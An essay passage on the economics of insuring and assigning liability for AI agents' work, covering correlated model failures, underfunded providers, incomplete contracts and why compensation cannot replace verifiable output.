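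*Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that firms will compete on their ability to take responsibility for results. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that Catalini calls this "liability as a service" and thinks the companies that understand the risks well enough to underwrite them will profit. A provider that pays for its agents' mistakes has a reason to check their work, and may be able to do so more cheaply than its customers because it knows how its agents tend to fail. Some of the checking then moves from the buyer to the provider, which will presumably include the cost in its price.

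Insurance works well when failures are independent. If an insurer covers 1,000 reports, each with a 1 percent chance of a $10,000 loss, it can expect about ten claims and will rarely see more than 20. A premium a little above $100 per report might be enough. But if all the reports come from the same model, and there is a 1 percent chance of a flaw that ruins every one, the insurer faces either no claims or $10 million in claims. The average loss is the same, but premiums of $100 would bring in only $100,000, so the insurer would have to hold far more capital or investigate the model.

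A small provider can also promise more than it could pay. If a provider with $50,000 in assets causes a $1 million loss, it bears at most 5 percent of the loss, so it has too little reason to prevent it. Its customers could demand insurance, but the insurer would want evidence that the provider checks its work.

Liability for an outcome covers only what the contract names. Liang gives the example of asking an agent to spend $10,000 building an app that brings in $100,000 a year. The task fits in one sentence and success can be measured with one number, but the owner might still reject an app that is legally doubtful or collapses after six months. The owner may think of these conditions only after seeing the agent's plan, and each one adds another check.

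Compensation also depends on someone noticing the harm. A customer who receives a wrong invoice will probably complain, but a company that left Spain on bad advice may never learn what it would have earned there. Some harm can't be repaired with money, so a hospital can't treat the chance of a fatal dosing error as an ordinary business cost.

Insurance alone can't meet Hydari and Muzaffar's condition for giving work to outside agents, which is that the output must be easy to verify and responsibility for it must be transferable. An insurer could agree to cover the losses from a wrong audit opinion. But a bank that asks for an audit before it lends wants an accountable auditor to have examined the books, and it can't tell from a promise of compensation whether the figures are right.
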